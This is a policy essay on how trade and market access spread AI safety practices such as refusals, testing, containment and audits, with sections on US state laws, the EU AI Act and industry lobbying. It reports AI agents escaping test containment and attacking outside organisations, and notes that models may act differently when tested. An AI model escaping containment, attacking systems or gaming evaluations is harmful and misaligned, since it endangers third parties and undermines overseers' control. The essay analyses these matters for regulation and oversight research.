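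Process standards spread unevenly in large part because a country can export from the production that meets a foreign standard and leave the rest unchanged. India could sell farmed shrimp to the United States without changing its trawlers, and some of its factories met American standards while others did not. Good laboratory practice spread more completely because companies could use one study in every market, so they saved money by meeting the common standard.

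The location of the harm did not predict every case, because European governments also acted to protect animals in North American traps and foreign laboratories. But those rules took years of delay and compromise, whereas importing countries have long insisted on inspecting foreign drug factories to protect their own patients. Steel allows a closer comparison, because the EU now charges importers for a foreign mill's carbon dioxide but not for its sulphur dioxide, as the location of the harm predicts. However, carbon can also cost European steelmakers far more than sulphur controls do, so they had more reason to ask for the charge.

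## What the findings imply for the spread of AI safety practices

Nobody has yet tested whether open markets spread AI safety practices or hold them back. Any prediction is an inference from other industries, such as cars, medicines and steel, which all differ from AI in important ways.

The findings apply differently to different AI safety practices, because rules about some would be product standards and rules about others process standards. Most chatbots refuse dangerous requests, such as one for instructions to make a nerve agent. A rule requiring this would be a product standard, because a buyer can type the request and see whether the chatbot refuses. Developers also test new models for dangerous abilities and secure the computers they run on. Rules about that work are process standards, because a buyer can't tell from the finished chatbot how carefully the developer did it. Some of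 the testing makes the model safer for its users, as good manufacturing practice does for medicines, while some protects outsiders from a model that the developer may never sell.

### A refusal and a safety test

The table applies the five causes to both practices.

| Cause | Refusing dangerous requests | Testing and security during development |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer indifference | Little voluntary spread: few buyers would pay for refusals | Little voluntary spread, unless business customers ask for proof |
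| Harm at the place of production | Spreads: people can misuse the answers in any country | Spreads: a model that escapes can attack computers anywhere |
| Costly verification | Spreads: anyone with an account can test it | Stays local unless developers admit evaluators |
| Legal limits | Spreads where a government can block the service | Depends on whether the law covers models before they go on sale |
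| Divisible production | Stays local: a filter can depend on the user's country | Spreads with any model sold in the strict market, but not to models that nobody sells |

For both practices, the harm can reach people who never bought the product. Importing governments therefore have more reason to act than they do over sulphur dioxide from a foreign steelworks. Buyers have less reason to act, because a customer who never asks about nerve agents gains almost nothing from a model that refuses to discuss them.

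Inspectors can test from anywhere whether a model refuses dangerous requests, but they need many attempts. Suppose one disguised request in 1,000 gets a dangerous answer. An inspector who makes 200 attempts has an 18 per cent chance of finding the problem, and needs about 3,000 for a 95 per cent chance. Volkswagen designed its cars to behave differently when they detected a test, and a model may do the same even if nobody designed it to.

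An AI developer can vary refusals by country more easily than a carmaker can vary exhaust systems, because the developer can add a filter to a finished model. Suppose a strict country requires chatbots to refuse detailed questions about hacking. Refusing them everywhere would lose the developer $30 million a year in sales to security professionals in other countries, while a filter for the strict country alone would cost $2 million a year. The developer would save $28 million a year by keeping two versions. But hardly any honest customer needs instructions for a nerve agent, so refusing those requests everywhere would lose almost no sales. Developers will therefore probably extend a required refusal to other countries only when doing so loses them few sales.

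This prediction covers chatbots that run on the developer's own computers. If people can download a model, they can also retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests, so a model that met a standard at release may not keep meeting it.

### Where the comparison with steel holds and where it fails

A developer that skips a safety test saves money and time, and its customers cannot tell, just as steel buyers cannot tell whether a mill cleaned its smoke. Competition can therefore push developers to test less. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that such a race to the bottom could make the dangers of AI more acute.

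But a steel company can export from its cleanest mill without cleaning up the others, while an AI developer usually trains a model once and sells it in many countries. If testing costs $50 million, the developer pays that to enter the strict market and nothing more to sell the same tested model elsewhere. The carmaker in the earlier example paid the extra cost *c* on every car, but the AI developer pays nothing extra for each additional customer, so it has no reason to train a separate, untested model for lax markets. A development rule tied to market access should therefore spread further than a steelworks limit, and perhaps further than some refusals.

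A delay required in one market is harder to extend to others. Suppose testing takes 60 days and the new model would earn $10 million a day in the strict market and $30 million a day elsewhere. Waiting everywhere would postpone $2.4 billion of sales, while waiting only in the strict market would postpone $600 million. The developer would probably release the model elsewhere first, and users there would have it for two months before testing was finished. A government could prevent this by requiring the tests before the model goes on sale anywhere, but developers would have more reason to fight such a rule or leave its market.

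A developer will give up a strict market if complying costs more than the developer earns there. In 2024 Meta excluded people and companies based in the EU from the licence for its newest image-reading models, blaming unpredictable European regulation.

Conditions on market access don't constrain a model that stays inside the company. A developer could use its most capable model for research and sell only weaker ones that meet every rule. The internal model can still cause harm, for example by breaking into other organisations' systems. Market access therefore gives regulators only weak leverage, as with a limit on steelworks, even though the harm can cross borders as carbon dioxide does.

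A government could close the gap by setting conditions for the company instead of the model. It might let a developer sell in its market only if the developer contains all its models, including those it uses privately. The United States did something similar under its shrimp import rules when it judged a country's whole fishing policy, not just the boat that caught a shipment. Such a rule would regulate much of what foreign laboratories do internally, and their home governments might object.

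If a rule applies to models sold in a state, it matters less where developers train them. Developers could avoid a rule that covers only training in the state by using a data centre in another state, much as firms under California's carbon cap moved production to Texas.

Governments may also hold back for fear of losing a technological race. Scharpf's "killer argument" was about lost sales, but the AI version also involves military power. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a pause in AI development partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Opponents can use the same argument against the slower pace he supports instead. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* attributes the US government's opposition to state AI laws to worries that regulation would slow development.

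### A 2022 forecast for European rules

In August 2022, when the EU's AI Act was still a proposal, Siegmann and Anderljung tentatively predicted that companies would build some AI products to EU rules and sell them in other countries too, and that other governments would copy parts of the law. They were mainly referring to the uses of AI that the proposal called "high-risk", which they estimated at 5 to 15 per cent of the European AI market. They expected the rules to spread most through products such as medical devices and some systems for managing workers, and less through credit scoring, which companies already adapt to each region.

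It is too early to judge the main part of this forecast. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing most of them until as late as December 2027. It said that technical standards were not ready and that companies needed more time. Fear of losing AI investment may also have contributed, which would make the delay an example of regulatory chill.

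Their expectations about general-purpose models were more accurate. They thought the final law might cover these models, and it does. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed a European code of practice for complying with the law, while Meta refused. A developer that tests a model to meet the code has also tested it for its American customers. But several of the signatories had published safety policies before the code existed, so we can't credit Europe with all their current safety practices.

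South Korea passed a broad AI law in December 2024 that, like Europe's, places heavier duties on riskier uses. None of the EU's duties had yet begun, so Korean exporters had no investment in European compliance to protect. If Europe influenced the law, it was because officials copied or anticipated the European rules, which is not the mechanism Vogel describes. China, which Siegmann and Anderljung thought more likely than the United States to follow Europe, has mostly written its own rules.

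They also doubted that the United States would adopt stricter rules than the EU. They have been right about federal law, which still has no general safety requirements for advanced AI. They mentioned that California's rules might influence federal ones, but so far other states have responded more than Congress has.

### Safety laws in California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, adopted on 29 September 2025, requires developers of the most capable models, often called frontier models, to publish reports on their safety testing. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also report serious incidents to the state and publish a safety framework, which sets out how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, summarises the threshold for catastrophe as injuries to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage.

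Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that Governor Gavin Newsom called the law a blueprint for other states. New York's RAISE Act followed on 19 December 2025, and IAPP's *The new frontier* describes both laws as imposing transparency and accountability on frontier developers. Illinois enacted a similar law in July 2026, and *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) reports that the state modelled it on the California and New York laws. CSIS also lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

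New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before California adopted SB 53, so New York did not simply follow California. The bill as first passed would have barred developers from releasing models that posed certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it only if the legislature amended it, and the amended law dropped the ban and came closer to California's. California's example may therefore have made New York's law weaker than its legislators first wanted.

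Illinois went further than California by requiring annual independent audits of developers' safety practices (Edinger, 2026, *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*). The three laws have thus moved toward both stricter and weaker standards, although even the weakest requires more than most American states do.

Vogel's account fits only in part. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed, and a developer that already publishes a safety framework loses little when a second state requires the same document. But companies adopted the practice before the law required it. Anthropic published such a policy in 2023, and at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish theirs. The states mostly made a voluntary practice mandatory. Alarm about AI and the lack of a federal law also gave them reasons to act that were unrelated to what companies wanted.

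Audits may spread more easily if states accept each other's, because developers would save money by not repeating them in each state, as chemical companies did with tests under common laboratory rules. But AI developers could also save money by persuading Congress to override the state laws, so their support for uniform rules doesn't necessarily mean they want strict ones.

The federal government could end this spread much as it ended some of California's car rules. President Trump warned states against regulating AI in December 2025, but *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) found that some states were regulating it more than before. Unlike a presidential warning, legislation passed by Congress can override state laws.

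Even if every state adopted these laws, developers might not test their models any better. Chemical companies joined Responsible Care without cutting pollution faster, and an AI company can likewise publish a framework that commits it to little. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as a starting point, because AI changes too quickly for detailed rules and the public can hold developers to published commitments. This argument is reasonable if someone can find out whether developers keep those commitments.

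California's law covers some models that never go on sale. Large developers must summarize for the state how they assess catastrophic risks from using their models internally. California can demand this partly because many leading developers have their offices there. Other governments have less power over what happens inside those companies.

### Models that escaped during testing

Events in 2026 raised the question of whether European law covers models still in the laboratory. In July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, which carry out computer tasks on their own, had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. Anthropic said its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

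Both companies gave the European Commission documents voluntarily. Constantin (2026) writes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the Commission's AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The office had gained its enforcement powers on 2 August. It asked developers about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. On security, it asked whether they run models in environments the models cannot break out of, which is a question about process.

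On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open that month or slip to January, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The Commission says only that it is assessing the companies' replies. A fine can reach 3 per cent of a company's yearly sales, or $600 million for a company with $20 billion in sales.

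Some lawyers argue that the AI Act does not apply because both incidents happened during testing. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. It also requires developers of the most powerful models to assess risks that may come from development as well as from sale or use. The Commission could argue that a test stops being a laboratory exercise once the model breaks into someone else's computers, or that the developer failed to assess the risk. The companies could answer that they never meant to test anything outside the laboratory.

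If the exemption covers these incidents, the EU will have less power over AI laboratories than the FDA has over foreign drug factories. That limit would come from EU law rather than a trade treaty, so the EU could remove it. If the Commission wins, developers that want to sell in Europe will have to show that they contain their models wherever they test them. This would be the clearest case so far of market access spreading a process standard in AI.

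The rule would still leave out developers that sell nothing in Europe. If it applies only to models that a company later puts on the European market, a developer could avoid it by keeping its most dangerous models for its own use.

### Why an AI company would ask for binding rules

On 30 November 2026 Amodei proposed five principles for American legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside the companies, speed limits on using AI to build better AI, and a slower pace for the most advanced models. Under the speed limits, developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. He also suggested letting the government block training or releases. He argued that only a law could make every company comply (VandeHei and Allen 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

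All five are mainly process standards, and Scharpf's argument suggests that companies will usually resist such costly rules. A company might still ask for them if it wants to slow down but would fall behind its competitors by doing so alone. If one developer waits 90 days and its competitor does not, the competitor gains a three-month lead. A law that binds both companies solves this Prisoner's Dilemma.

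Some evidence supports this reading. Anthropic says it delayed the first stage of training for its next model by six weeks and has begun working with embedded evaluators. OpenAI's founders called for shared limits on the same day as Amodei, which they would have had little reason to do if the limits were designed to help Anthropic against OpenAI. Their support does not show that the limits would be fair to smaller companies.

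David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to suit itself. He argued that large developers can absorb the fixed costs of such rules while companies building small, specialised models cannot. Gaining that advantage over smaller rivals is the bootlegger's motive in Yandle's story. A $50 million compliance programme would take 0.25 per cent of revenue for a developer earning $20 billion a year, but 10 per cent for one earning $500 million. Sacks's objection is weaker if the law covers only the largest developers, as California's framework duty does, but a growing company would then face a sudden cost on reaching the threshold.

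After an earlier version of the plan appeared, Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. A leader may keep its position more easily if everyone must slow down.

A draft bill that Anthropic gave to members of Congress supports the sceptics. It would have let the government block a model only over a foreseeable and imminent risk of catastrophe, and would have overridden some state laws (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026). Hashim judged it much weaker than a competing bill in Congress and thought it served the company's business interests (*Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, 2026). The draft fits Maggi and Ossa's prediction that producers who help write a common rule will try to loosen it. After safety advocates protested, Anthropic said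 it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026). Amodei's November principles, which came six weeks later, are more demanding than the draft.

The draft also let developers pay their own evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the results. That condition would not have solved the problem in Gujarat, where auditors feared losing clients. Assigning the evaluators and paying them from a common fund, as the Gujarat experiment did, would remove this pressure.

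Both readings can be true, since Anthropic may believe that slower development is safer and also expect to do well under the rules it proposes. The terms it accepts in negotiations will be better evidence of its motives than its own statements about them. The sceptics' case would be weaker if Anthropic supported rules that burden it more than its competitors, and stronger if it supported strict duties for others and exceptions for itself.

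Amodei also thinks the market can spread good practice without a law. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and that those companies then take more interest in those practices. Skilled researchers are scarce, so they may influence a developer more than shoppers influence a clothing brand. But this is one employer's account of its own recruiting, and a competitor could take an interest in a practice without adopting it well.

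Companies signed a voluntary accord on safety at the White House in September, but Congress had passed no new AI law by early December. That may change after Democrats take control of both chambers in January, though Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, says the White House may resist. If no law follows, developers may abandon their voluntary promises, as California's truck makers did once they saw little chance that the rule would return.

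### How to test the predictions

Researchers can check these predictions over the next few years, and should record what developers do before new rules take effect.

| Prediction | What to measure | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals that lose sales vary by country | Refusal rates for identical requests from accounts in strict and lax countries | Similar rates even where laws differ |
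| Testing for a strict market also covers lax ones, though release there may come sooner | Each model's tests and its release date in every market | Separate, less-tested models for lax markets |
| Containment rules for internal models stay local unless market access depends on them | Security at laboratories under different laws, as found by outside evaluators | Equally strict containment where no law requires it |
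| Evaluators whom developers choose report fewer problems | Repeat evaluations by people whom the regulator assigns at random | Matching results |
| Developers resist delays more than paperwork | Lobbying records for each provision of a bill | Equal opposition to both |

The third measurement needs care because developers may adopt strict containment at home to satisfy a foreign government. Researchers should therefore compare companies that sell in the strict market with those that do not, and track both groups from before the rule took effect.

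A marketplace that sells access to AI models could find out whether business customers care about testing by showing independent audit results for some models but not others. It could choose the models at random and swap the two groups after a few weeks, as the coffee researchers did with their labels. It could then raise the price of the models with results shown to see whether customers will pay for the tests.

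The number of incidents that developers report is a poor measure of safety. A company that looks harder will find more incidents, and a new reporting law will raise the count even if nothing has become more dangerous. A better measure is the share of serious problems found by outside evaluators that the developer had already reported.

There are only a few frontier developers, so statistical studies like those of exhaust limits will not be possible for some time. Researchers can learn more by following particular provisions from one law to the next. If Illinois's audit requirement spreads, for example, researchers can ask whether developers who already paid for audits lobbied for it elsewhere, and whether those developers had opposed it in Illinois.
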